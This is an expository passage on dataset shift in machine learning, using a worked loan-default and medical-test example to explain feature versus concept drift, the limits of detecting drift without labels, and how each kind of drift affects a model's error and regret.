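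The assumption that everything is stable given U rules out nothing by itself, because U could simply be the time period, so it needs a further assumption to be useful. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) adds a *proxy*, a measured variable that carries indirect information about U. The lender might use regional unemployment figures. A proxy is imperfect when several values of U produce the same distribution of the proxy, as when two quite different kinds of downturn lead to the same unemployment rate.

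Widmer and Kubat described a program that had to learn when a machine in a cluster was overloaded and should hand work to others. The true rule depended on how much of the work needed the disk, the processor or memory, but the program's only inputs were the lengths of various queues. When the mix of work changed, the same queue lengths could mean something different. The mix presumably affected the queue lengths too, in which case both kinds of drift occurred.

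A general principle lies behind these cases. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls it *sparse mechanism shift*. One writes the joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends only on its direct causes, which for the lender is

P(Z) × P(X|Z) × P(Y|X,Z)

A small change in the world should then usually alter only one or a few factors. Here it alters only P(Z). In a factorisation that does not follow the causes, changing a single mechanism tends to alter many terms. P(X) and P(Y|X) form such a factorisation when a confounder is missing from the data, so we should expect them to change together. The principle describes what usually happens, and there can be exceptions. For example, a government that responded to the recession with debt relief would change P(Y|X,Z) as well.

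### A change in how common the outcome is

Label shift can produce both kinds of drift without a third variable. Suppose the input X is a medical test result and the target Y is illness. The test is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people, and the share of people who are ill rises from 10 to 30 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are ill | 0.10 | 0.30 |
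| Ill people with a positive result | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Share of results that are positive | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Probability of illness after a positive result | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Probability of illness after a negative result | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The test works as it did before, but P(X) and P(Y|X) have both changed, as they did under label shift in the loan data. A doctor who still told patients with a positive result that they had an even chance of having the disease would be badly wrong.

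*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of drift detection for pretrained models of tabular data, states that a change in the class proportions changes the mixture of inputs "and therefore moves p(X)". This is true with two classes for any input whose distribution differs between them, but it can fail with three or more. Suppose a fever occurs in 90 per cent of patients with disease A, 50 per cent with B and 10 per cent with C, and the shares of the diseases go from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Half of all patients have a fever in both periods, because B gained equally from A and C, whose fever rates average to B's. But the probability that a feverish patient has B has gone from 0.2 to 0.6. Label shift has therefore produced pure concept drift, which could not be detected from fever records alone. Such an exact balance is unlikely with many inputs, though a near balance may be enough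 to hide the change from a statistical test.

Whether a change causes one kind of drift or both can depend on whether the model predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses the example of altitude and temperature. Altitude affects temperature in much the same way in every country, but some countries are flat and others are mountainous. A model that predicts temperature from altitude therefore faces feature drift alone (covariate shift) when it moves between a flat country and a mountainous one. A model that predicts altitude from temperature, using the same records, faces both kinds of drift, because a cold reading is stronger evidence of high altitude in a mountainous country than in a flat one.

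Reddy and colleagues judge that in 11 of 16 datasets from recent benchmark studies, the inputs cause the target. In the other five, some inputs are effects of the target, but far more are causes. If this pattern holds more widely, textbook label shift is uncommon in tabular data, and the confounded graph deserves more attention than it gets.

The direction of causation between X and Y also matters when the measuring instrument changes. Removing Z → Y from the lender's graph left only feature drift, but only because debt was a cause of default. A test result is an effect of illness, so P(Y|X) can change even without Z → Y. Suppose the clinic changes supplier, and the new kit gives a positive result for 20 per cent of healthy people instead of 10, while the share of people who are ill stays at 10 per cent. Positive results rise from 18 to 27 per cent, and the probability of illness after a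 positive result falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The new kit therefore causes both feature drift and concept drift, even though it has no influence on who is ill.

Roschewitz, writing on medical imaging, classes both a new scanner and a change in the mix of patients as covariate shift, and treats a change in disease prevalence separately. That is reasonable if the diagnosis is clear from the image whichever scanner took it. If the image leaves the diagnosis uncertain, a new scanner can change how likely a faint shadow is to indicate disease, just as the new kit changed the meaning of a positive result.

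### Who enters the data, and what the entries mean

A dataset contains only the cases that somebody let in. Let S=1 for an applicant whom the lender accepts. Among accepted applicants, the distribution of outcomes is

P(Y|X,S=1) = P(Y|X) × P(S=1|X,Y) / P(S=1|X)

If acceptance depends only on recorded debt, the last two terms are equal and cancel, so P(Y|X) does not change. Suppose the lender starts refusing half of high-debt applicants at random. The high-debt share falls from 0.2 to 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and the default rates stay at 0.1 and 0.7. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tabular data, uses this principle to create artificial covariate shift. It picks a random point among the possible feature values and gives more weight to nearby rows. Because the weights don't depend on the label, P(Y|X) stays the same wherever the new distribution has support.

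Most admission rules use information that never reaches the model. Suppose the lender starts to demand proof of a secure job, and the file does not record job security. In the reference period, half of high-debt borrowers had secure jobs, and 50 per cent of these defaulted, against 90 per cent of the rest. Among low-debt borrowers, 80 per cent had secure jobs, with default rates of 5 per cent for them and 30 per cent for the others. These figures average out to the familiar 70 and 10 per cent. Under the new rule only people with secure jobs get loans:

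| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers with high debt | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Default rate at low debt | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Default rate at high debt | 0.70 | 0.50 |

No applicant has changed in any way, but the lender's data show both kinds of drift. The old model would now overstate everyone's risk.

Selecting participants by outcome produces label shift. Researchers who study a rare disease often recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, because a random sample would contain too few patients. In such a study, the original test would be positive for half the participants, and 90 per cent of those who tested positive would be ill. In a population where one person in ten is ill, the test would be positive for 18 per cent of people, and 50 per cent of those would be ill. A model fitted to the study data and used in that population is subject to both feature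 drift and concept drift from the first day, even if nothing changes over time.

Selection can also happen by accident. *When to Trust a PFN* swapped the labels of whole classes and left the inputs unchanged to simulate pure concept drift. On one dataset, Covertype, the sampling procedure drew cases class by class, so relabelling slightly changed which inputs it drew and introduced a little feature drift into the test data.

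Changes in how data are recorded have similar effects. Suppose the credit bureau starts to include instalment loans from shops in the debt field, and a quarter of the borrowers previously recorded as low-debt, or 20 per cent of all borrowers, now count as high-debt. Suppose also that 25 per cent of these people default, compared with 5 per cent of those who stay in the low-debt group. The recorded high-debt share doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The default rate falls from 0.70 to (0.14 + 0.05)/0.4 = 0.475 at high debt, and from 0.10 to 0.05 at low debt. Both groups look safer, although the same number of people default, because the people who moved were riskier than the group they left and safer than the group they joined. Medical statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. It appears when better scans move patients from an early to a late stage of a disease and survival seems to improve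 in both.

The most extreme case is a coding error. If a software update swaps the codes for low and high debt, the share of borrowers with X=1 jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and their default rate drops from 0.7 to 0.1. This is large drift of both kinds, and the remedy is to swap the codes back. By contrast, if the lender redefines default as 60 days without payment instead of 90, only the concept drifts and P(X) stays the same. It is usually worth checking whether anyone has changed a form, a rule or a supplier before looking for causes in the economy.

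### The answer depends on the features

In the recession example, P(Y|X) drifted because the file did not contain Z. Suppose the lender adds a field recording whether the borrower's region is in recession. The input is then the pair (X,Z), and P(Y|X,Z) never changed. For the same people and loans, the concept drift is gone and only a change in the inputs remains.

The additive measure of Federici and colleagues shows what happens to the amounts, for equal numbers of records from each period:

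| | Debt only | Debt and recession |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the period in the inputs (bits) | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| Further information in the outcome, given the inputs (bits) | 0.021 | 0 |
| Total (bits) | 0.040 | 0.214 |

Feature drift rises more than tenfold, by more than the 0.021 bits of concept drift removed, because the new field strongly indicates the period. A lender that recorded more about its borrowers would tend to see more feature drift, even though its model might be performing better than before. The model can improve only if the reference data include enough recession borrowers to learn from, and one in ten is probably plenty here. If there had been none, the reference period would have had no default rate for them, and the new field would have revealed the problem without helping the model predict their defaults.

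In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher Corfield points out that dataset shift may come from ignoring some feature of how the data were collected, and that including this feature would leave only covariate shift. This becomes trivial if the date itself is an input, because P(Y|X,date) is then a fixed function by definition and concept drift cannot exist. But no future date occurs in the reference data, so adding the date doesn't help the lender. Corfield notes that if all we know is whether a record belongs to the training or the test sample, a model that treats the two as far apart cannot learn from the training data at all. To be useful, a feature has to take values that recur, as recessions do.

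Including an irrelevant feature can also create covariate shift. In Corfield's example, the top-left pixel of a scanned digit is dark in 80 per cent of the training images and 20 per cent of the test images, but has no bearing on which digit the image shows. Removing that pixel from the inputs may remove the covariate shift. Ignoring it requires background knowledge, because the same difference in an unfamiliar variable would be worrying.

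*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of adding a missing variable to real data. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then used it in Puerto Rico. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points, and they attributed most of the fall to a change in P(Y|X). The change was largest among educated people in fields such as management, law and teaching, where communication matters. They suspected that language was the reason, so they added the census field on English proficiency to the inputs, and the fall shrank to 2.1 points. They posit that income given the old features *and* English proficiency is similar in the two places. The result supports this, though they present the study as an illustration and do not test the claim directly. Adding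 the same field brought no significant improvement when they used the model in South Dakota, where English proficiency was presumably not what differed.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing variables also explain why concept drift is common in tables and rarer in images. A photograph usually contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, while a row of census data leaves out most of what determines an income. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried to supply the missing context. They used a language model to turn Wikipedia's text on each US state's economy into a list of numbers, which they attached to every record from that state. Combined with retraining on 32 labelled records from the new state, this raised the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) for predicting who has public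 health insurance by 1.4 points on average over 2,550 pairs of states. The gain is modest, perhaps because a description shared by a whole state doesn't identify which residents differ from their counterparts elsewhere.

### Propositions about hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues base their theory on the confounded graph. They start with a simulation in which a hidden variable has a different average in each environment (their word for a period or place). Y rises with X within every environment, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, to the regression recovers the upward slope because they are a rough proxy for the hidden variable.

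Their first proposition concerns the information that a model's prediction Ŷ carries about the true outcome. With E for the environment, and with the raw inputs in place of features extracted from them, it reads

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(X;Y|E) + ½[I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X)] + ½[I(X;E) − I(X;E|Y)] − I(X;Y|Ŷ)

The first term is the information the inputs carry about the outcome within each environment, and the last is the information they carry that the prediction does not use. The terms in brackets measure, in order, the changes in P(Y), P(Y|X), P(X) and P(X|Y). The equation is correct, but its two brackets are always equal, since each is another way of writing I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|E). Either bracket without its ½ could therefore replace both. Concept drift appears with a minus sign and feature drift with a plus, but because the four quantities are tied together, one cannot reduce the first, or increase the second,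 and leave everything else unchanged.

The second proposition is that the bracketed terms cancel if a confounder is present and the inputs either only cause the target or are only caused by it. A good model then needs only to use what holds within each environment, so Reddy and colleagues argue for learning environment-specific relationships instead of searching for one that holds everywhere.

For the case where X causes Y, the proof uses two inequalities based on the graph. One requires the first bracket to be at least zero, and the other requires the second to be at most zero. Since the brackets are equal, both inequalities can hold only if both brackets are exactly zero, which the graph does not guarantee. The recession example has the required graph, with Z affecting X and Y and X affecting Y, but both brackets equal 0.018 bits (0.039 − 0.021 for the first and 0.019 − 0.001 for the second),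 so the second inequality fails. The proposition is therefore not true in general, though it may still serve as an approximation. In this example, the neglected 0.018 bits is about 9 per cent of the roughly 0.195 bits that the inputs carry about the outcome within each period.

The third proposition is about adding features. Reddy and colleagues call a variable *informative* if it is neither a cause nor an effect of Y but still helps to predict Y, given X and the environment. Regional unemployment figures would qualify if they merely reflected the conditions that make people default. Adding such a variable increases feature drift, the change in P(X|Y) and the information about Y within each environment, and it reduces concept drift. The first three cannot fall, because an extra variable cannot remove information.

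The fourth part, on concept drift, is the one a lender would care about most, and it rests on an equation. With W for the added variable,

I(Y;E|X) − I(Y;E|X,W) = I(Y;W|X) − I(Y;W|X,E)

The left side is the reduction in concept drift. It is positive only if W is more informative about the outcome when the environment is unknown than when it is known. Reddy and colleagues' argument that this must be so has a faulty step. They say that conditioning "usually reduces mutual information" unless it involves a common effect of other variables, which E is not, but conditioning on a common cause can also increase mutual information.

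Suppose that at every level of debt, half the borrowers live in the north and half in the south. In the reference period, northern employers are cutting jobs, and 30 per cent of northern borrowers default, compared with 10 per cent of southern ones. Later the job cuts move south and the two rates swap. Region reflects hidden local conditions but does not itself cause default, so it is an informative variable in the required sense. Without region, the default rate is 20 per cent in both periods and there is no concept drift. When the lender adds region to the file, P(Y|X) differs between the two periods for every borrower, and the measure of concept drift rises from 0 to 0.047 bits. If everyone in the north and nobody in the south had defaulted in the reference period, and the reverse had happened later, the measure would have risen from 0 to 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome.

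Informative features may well reduce concept drift in most real cases. They did in Reddy and colleagues' simulations, English proficiency apparently did in Puerto Rico, and recording the recession removes the drift altogether. But *Analysis of Drifting Features* had already pointed out that drift in one variable given a set of others can disappear when the set grows or shrinks. A finding of "no concept drift" therefore holds only for the features used to reach it, and a lender that adds a field to its model has to check again.

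## Why the size of one does not reveal the size of the other

Without a further assumption about what is causing the change, a lender cannot conclude from a large change in the inputs that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed too, or from a small one that it has stayed the same. Lenders may be tempted to draw these conclusions because outcomes arrive late and one event often causes both kinds of drift.

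### Any inputs can go with any relation

Choose any distribution of debt, p(x), and any default rate for each level of debt, which gives a conditional distribution q(y|x). Their product is never negative, and it sums to 1:

Σₓ Σ_y p(x) q(y|x) = Σₓ p(x) = 1

This holds because the probabilities of default and repayment sum to 1 at each level of debt. The product is therefore a valid joint distribution, with p as its P(X) and q as its P(Y|X). Under the definitions of the two drifts, a change in one factor neither requires nor prevents a change in the other.

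In the loan example, the reference default rates were 10 per cent at low debt and 70 per cent at high debt. If the share of high-debt borrowers stays at 0.2, posterior drift (the average change in the default rate) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. It reaches 0.86 if every low-debt borrower now defaults and every high-debt borrower repays. If the high-debt share rises to 0.5, feature drift goes from 0 to 0.3, but the range for posterior drift only narrows to between 0 and 0.83. The lender can therefore infer almost nothing about the amount of concept drift from the amount of feature drift.

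The possible range of concept drift does shrink when the inputs change a great deal. With equal numbers of records from the two periods, the information measures of feature drift and concept drift cannot add up to more than 1 bit, because 1 bit is enough to identify the period. If feature drift measures 0.9 bits, concept drift can measure at most 0.1. The limit is this low because few inputs occur in both periods, which leaves little to compare, so a low value for concept drift doesn't show that the relation between inputs and outcome is stable.

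In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) built test data to which they could add feature drift, concept drift or both. They used eight synthetic datasets and three real ones, on electricity prices, forest cover and weather. For each dataset, they made two input distributions by dividing the input space with a random decision tree, and two conditional distributions by switching labels, which gave four combinations.

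### A correlation depends on the cause

The two drifts can still be closely related in a particular system. In the recession example, everything followed from the share of borrowers who lived in recession regions:

| Borrowers in recession regions | Borrowers with high debt | Default rate at high debt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 49% |
| 30% | 29% | 61% |
| 60% | 38% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% | 78% |

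A lender with long enough records could estimate the default rate from the share of high-debt borrowers. The estimate would be accurate as long as the spread of recession was the only thing that changed.

Now suppose a price-comparison website starts sending the lender more high-debt applicants, with the same regional mix among them as before. The high-debt share rises from 23 to 38 per cent, so the lender expects a default rate of 72 per cent, but the rate stays at 49. Or suppose a court ruling makes it easier to walk away from a loan. Defaults rise at every level of debt, but the lender expects no change because the share of high-debt borrowers is still 23 per cent.

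A correlation between feature drift and concept drift therefore depends on what caused past shifts. It may be useful for estimating one from the other if those causes recur, but a correlation observed over many recessions is of little use when a court ruling causes the shift.

### What a test on unlabelled data can detect

The same freedom limits every test that uses only inputs. Let s be an unlabelled sample, such as a month of applications, with probability P₀(s) under the reference distribution and P₁(s) under the current one. A test raises an alarm on s with probability a(s), which is 0 or 1 unless the test is randomized. Its false-alarm rate is Σ a(s)P₀(s), and its detection rate is Σ a(s)P₁(s).

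Under pure concept drift, P(X) stays the same, so P₁(s) = P₀(s) for every sample and the two rates are equal. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm only 5 per cent of the time, even if every default rate has changed.

When the inputs do change, the gap between the two rates has an upper limit:

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ a(s)[P₁(s) − P₀(s)] ≤ ½ Σ |P₁(s) − P₀(s)|

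The left-hand sum is largest when a(s) is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere, which leaves only the positive differences. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the positive and negative differences have totals of equal size. The largest value of the sum is therefore half the sum of absolute differences, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the sample.

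The distance is calculated for the whole sample, so it can grow as data accumulate. If the high-debt share goes from 20 to 21 per cent, the distance is 0.01 for one borrower, about 0.10 for 100 independent borrowers, 0.78 for 10,000 and almost 1 for 100,000. A large lender can therefore detect even this trivial feature drift nearly every time. Under pure concept drift, the distance is 0 for any number of independent borrowers, so more feature data do not help detect it.

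Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves an equivalent bound and describes its core as folklore among concept drift researchers. Sanderink also notes an exception when records depend on one another. If borrowers' debts begin to rise and fall together, the distribution of the sample changes even though each borrower's distribution does not, and a test might detect that change.

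The bound also covers quantities that a model computes from the inputs, such as its scores, its confidence or its disagreement with a second model. A test on any of these is a test on the inputs, and the computation may discard information about the inputs but cannot add any.

An alarm can't show which kind of drift has occurred either. In cases A and C of the loan example, the high-debt share rose to 0.5, but the default rate changed only in case C. The inputs are the same, so any test on the inputs raises alarms equally often in both cases. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) states that without labels one can detect feature drift alone or a mixture of feature drift and concept drift. That is correct, but in the mixed case the test responds only to the change in P(X).

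Hinder and colleagues restate drift as dependence on the date, which leads to the same conclusion because unlabelled records contain the input and the date but not the outcome. Their survey therefore considers only feature drift in work without labels.

### The same obstacle when adapting a model

Instead of detecting drift, one could try to adapt the model to the new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines when a learning program is guaranteed to find a good classifier for the current distribution, given labelled examples from the reference distribution and unlabelled examples from the current one.

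Two of their examples can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose past borrowers' debts were spread evenly between £0 and £100,000. Those who owed between £70,000 and £90,000 defaulted, and everyone else repaid. The lender's model predicts repayment below a single cut-off and default above it. The best cut-off is £70,000, which misclassifies only the tenth of borrowers who owed more than £90,000.

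Now all applicants owe more than £90,000. If people with this much debt still repay their loans, the old cut-off misclassifies every applicant. Reweighting the past loans to match the new applicants, as Shimodaira proposed, moves the cut-off to £100,000 and corrects all of these errors. If people with this much debt have begun to default, the old cut-off classifies every applicant correctly and the reweighted one misclassifies them all. The program receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine whether to reweight.

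Assuming covariate shift would exclude the second situation here, because the relation has changed for people who owe more than £90,000. But Ben-David and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough in general. Suppose every past borrower owed an odd number of pounds and repaid, while every current borrower owes an even number. Over any wide range of debt the two distributions are almost identical, yet they have no input in common, so covariate shift holds whether the current borrowers all repay or all default. Any classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so its error rate is at least one half in one of them.

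The full theorem covers samples of any size. For every program there is a situation in which, with probability at least one half, its error rate is at least one half. The lack of overlap simplifies the argument but isn't necessary, since one could give each missing input a very small probability.

The natural objection, that nobody's risk of default depends on whether their debt is odd or even, is itself an assumption about P(Y|X), namely that borrowers with nearly equal debts carry similar risks. Earlier work had shown that adaptation can succeed if the two input distributions are similar and some classifier from a suitably simple class has low error on both joint distributions. Ben-David and colleagues show that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. The lender can check whether the inputs are similar without labels, but it has to know which current borrowers defaulted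 to check that a classifier has low error on them.

A common way to handle feature drift in a neural network is to train it so that its internal representations of the reference and current inputs have similar distributions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which the distributions match and the error on the reference data is low, but the network still fails on the current data.

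### A test on images and stocks

Sanderink illustrated the bound with an image classifier. A second model predicted the size of the classifier's error on each image from the image alone. Averaging these predictions over a batch gave a single score for the batch, and computing that score required no labels.

The measure of success was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad batch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every bad batch scores above every good one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. AUROC does not require choosing an alarm threshold.

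The images came from CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the same 10,000 photographs, making 95 batches. Sanderink counted a batch as bad if the classifier's average loss was more than twice its loss on the clean images, and 78 were bad. The pooled scores achieved an AUROC of 0.955, which means they ranked about 1,266 of the 1,326 pairs of a bad and a good batch correctly. The scores tracked the loss equally well for the corruptions that Sanderink classes as label-altering. Those corruptions also changed the pixels, so there was feature drift to detect.

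For the other half of the test, Sanderink left the clean images alone and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.458 to 16.260, but the pooled score never changed because the images were the same, so every comparison was a tie and the AUROC was exactly 0.500. In a comparison that judged batches by accuracy instead of loss, seven other label-free methods scored at least 0.998 on the corrupted images but 0.500 on the shuffled labels. As Sanderink says, the result for shuffled labels was "mechanically guaranteed", so it illustrates the theorem without adding evidence for it.

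The stock-market data are less clear. The model ranked up to 100 US companies connected with artificial intelligence by expected return, and a day counted as bad if the ranking was negatively correlated with the actual returns. Over 1,865 trading days, the average predicted error identified bad days with an AUROC of about 0.55, which Sanderink considers indistinguishable from chance. In the last 84 days, when the inputs were also shifting, the AUROC was 0.750.

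The low score is consistent with concept drift that was not visible in the inputs, but other explanations are possible. Stocks move together, so averaging over 100 of them removes much less noise than averaging over 10,000 photographs. Sanderink's main monitor, which had access to outcomes through past returns, scored only 0.507 on the same task, so bad days may have been hard to identify by any of these methods.

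Another monitor compared the ranking with the first five days of returns and detected sustained model breakdowns with an AUROC of 0.796. For breakdowns with no unusual input drift beforehand, its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.393 for a measure of input drift. Sanderink notes that this gap partly follows from how those breakdowns were chosen, since they were selected using the same measure of input drift.

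The study also used only one list of companies, which Sanderink chose with hindsight, and one family of ranking models in a historical simulation. The ranking model missed its pre-registered target on the final data. The figure of 0.55 may not be typical of other markets or models.

### Assumptions that link the two

The bound concerns detection without further assumptions. With the right assumption, a change in the inputs can reveal exactly how the relation has changed.

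Take the disease test that is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people. If label shift holds, these percentages still apply. With π for the current share of people who are ill, the share of positive results is

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.80π

If 34 per cent of results are now positive, then π = (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.30. Bayes' rule gives the probability of illness after a positive result as 0.27/0.34 = 0.79, up from 0.50. This rise is concept drift, and the clinic has calculated it without diagnosing anyone.

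This works only if different shares of illness produce different shares of positive results. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls P(X|Y) *injective* when no two distributions of Y lead to the same distribution of X. A test that is positive for half of ill people and half of healthy people is not injective. A record of fever is not injective either if there are three diseases, because the percentage of people with fever cannot determine the shares of all three. This is why label shift could go unnoticed in the earlier fever example.

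A weak test can be injective and still give too imprecise an estimate to be of much use. With 1,000 patients, the share of positive results has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.80 gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the share who are ill. If the test were positive for 60 per cent of ill people and 50 per cent of healthy people, the clinic would have to divide by the difference, 0.10, and the standard error would be about 16 points.

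Schölkopf and colleagues argue more generally about when the inputs carry information about the relation. They assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how common each value of the cause is. If P(effect|cause) changes, they see "no reason to believe" that P(cause) changes too. In their example, the basic mechanism by which cells splice genetic transcripts may well be the same in different species, even though the statistics of the species' genomes differ.

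Whether a change in P(X) is evidence of concept drift depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If X causes Y, P(X) describes the cause and P(Y|X) the mechanism, so neither contains information about the other, and even a large change in P(X) is no evidence of concept drift. If Y causes X, as illness causes a test result, the independent parts are P(Y) and P(X|Y). P(X) and P(Y|X) are both calculated from these two parts, so they usually contain information about each other. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) adds that in some of these cases they provably do.

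Schölkopf and colleagues do not prove theorems, but they tested one consequence. *Semi-supervised learning* adds unlabelled examples to a labelled training set. This should not help if the inputs cause the target, because a better estimate of P(X) would not improve the estimate of P(Y|X). Their reanalysis of results from three earlier studies fitted this prediction. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* reports similar findings for language processing. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) shows in a Bayesian model that extra observations of the cause do not help to learn the mechanism and may slow learning down. This is indirect evidence about drift, since the semi-supervised experiments concern learning from one distribution rather than a change between two.

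The argument also assumes no hidden common causes, so it does not apply to the recession example. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause, or selection by a common effect, can change both. Even without a hidden variable, "no reason to believe" is only a starting assumption, since a new law might restrict borrowing and make it easier to default on the same day.

Other assumptions tie P(Y|X) to the shape of P(X). Under the *cluster assumption*, inputs in the same cluster have the same label, so if the clusters move gradually, a model can follow them without new labels. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes assumptions under which unlabelled current data provably reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs. But if two clusters swap labels without moving, the change cannot be detected from the inputs alone.

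### Why unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption

The clinic's calculation relied on label shift, and the share of positive results cannot show that label shift is what happened. At least three explanations fit a rise from 18 to 34 per cent:

| What happened | Share who are ill | Probability of illness after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The disease became more common | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Other clinics began to refer people who had tested positive | 0.18 | 0.50 |
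| A faulty kit gives a positive result to 28% of healthy people | 0.10 | 0.26 |

If the disease has spread, someone who tests positive is more likely to have it than before. With referrals the probability is unchanged, which is covariate shift, and with the faulty kit it is lower. The amount of feature drift is the same in all three cases, so it does not reveal even the direction of the concept drift. Collecting more test results would only make the estimate of 34 per cent more precise.

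Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. If only 5 per cent of results were positive, the formula would give (0.05 − 0.10)/0.80 = −0.06 as the share of people who are ill. A share cannot be negative, so label shift with the old test could not be the explanation. With many inputs there are more opportunities for such a contradiction, but finding none does not prove the assumption. As shown at the start of this section, the observed P(X) can be combined with any P(Y|X), including ones that violate label shift.

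The assumption needs other evidence to support it, such as knowledge of how the test works, a check on the kit or a few outcomes. Among 20 patients chosen at random from those who tested positive, the clinic should expect to diagnose the disease in about 16 if the disease has spread, 10 if referrals are the cause, and 5 if the kit is faulty.

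## How each kind of drift changes a model's error

Lenders usually worry about drift because a model may start making more mistakes. Feature drift and concept drift can each raise the error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. A higher error rate doesn't always mean that a better model is available.

Suppose the lender's model predicts default when recorded debt is high (X=1) and repayment when it is low (X=0). The lender charges the expected defaulters more instead of refusing them, so it eventually learns everyone's outcome. The rule is wrong about low-debt borrowers who default and high-debt borrowers who repay. In the reference period its error rate is

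0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14

Each term is the share of borrowers at one level of debt multiplied by the rule's error rate at that level. Feature drift changes the shares, and concept drift changes the error rates at each level. The table applies this calculation to the earlier cases A, B and C and to three new ones.

| | Share with high debt | Default rate at low debt | Default rate at high debt | Error of the rule |
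|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Case A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Case B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Case C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Case D | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Case E | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Case F | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

Cases A and B have the same error rate for different reasons. Case A has more high-debt borrowers, whose outcomes are harder to predict. In case B, more of the high-debt borrowers repay, but the rule still predicts that they will default. In case D, feature drift lowers the error because hard-to-predict borrowers have become rarer. In case E, the concept has drifted at both levels of debt, but the error rate is unchanged because the increase in mistakes about low-debt borrowers exactly offsets the decrease in mistakes about high-debt borrowers.

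Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found a real example of feature drift with no clear effect on error. In a set of 590,000 card and online payments used for fraud detection, 190 of the 428 features changed significantly between the first half and the second. The model's performance either did not fall or fell only in some of the periods tested. Dasari concluded that the feature drift "did not translate into concept drift", but a steady error rate does not rule out concept drift, as case E shows. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, warn that such harmless changes can cause false alarms. Unlike the false alarms of a statistical test, these occur when the distribution really has changed.

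The sizes of the two drifts do put an upper limit on the error. Chen and Xia prove that

current error ≤ reference error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

where the two shifts are their optimal-transport measures. The multiplier a depends on how sharply the model's predictions change with the inputs and how sensitive the loss is to those predictions, and b on how sensitive the loss is to the outcome. Both multipliers are 1 here if the two levels of debt are one unit apart and so are the two outcomes. In case B the limit is 0.14 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.20, which is exactly the error. In case A it is 0.14 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.62, about three times the error, and in case D it is 0.38 even though the error falls to 0.11.

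### Error and regret

*Regret* is the deployed model's error minus the error of the best model for the current distribution. It is the most that replacing the deployed model could reduce error. The best model predicts the more common outcome at each level of debt.

In case A, most high-debt borrowers still default and most low-debt borrowers still repay, so the old rule is still the best. Its regret is zero, and retraining on the same features cannot lower the error, although adding a new feature might. In case B, only 40 per cent of high-debt borrowers default, so the best rule now predicts repayment for everyone. The new rule's error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the old rule's regret is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04.

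The old rule was the best one in the reference period, so its regret then was zero. It follows that

change in error = change in the best possible error + current regret

| | Change in error | Change in the best possible error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Case B | +0.06 | +0.02 | 0.04 |
| Case C | +0.21 | +0.11 | 0.10 |
| Case D | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Case E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
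| Case F | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

In case F, fewer borrowers default at both levels of debt. The old rule makes as many mistakes as before, but a rule that predicts everyone will repay would now have a lower error, 0.10. A lender that monitored only the old rule's error rate would not notice that a better rule was available.

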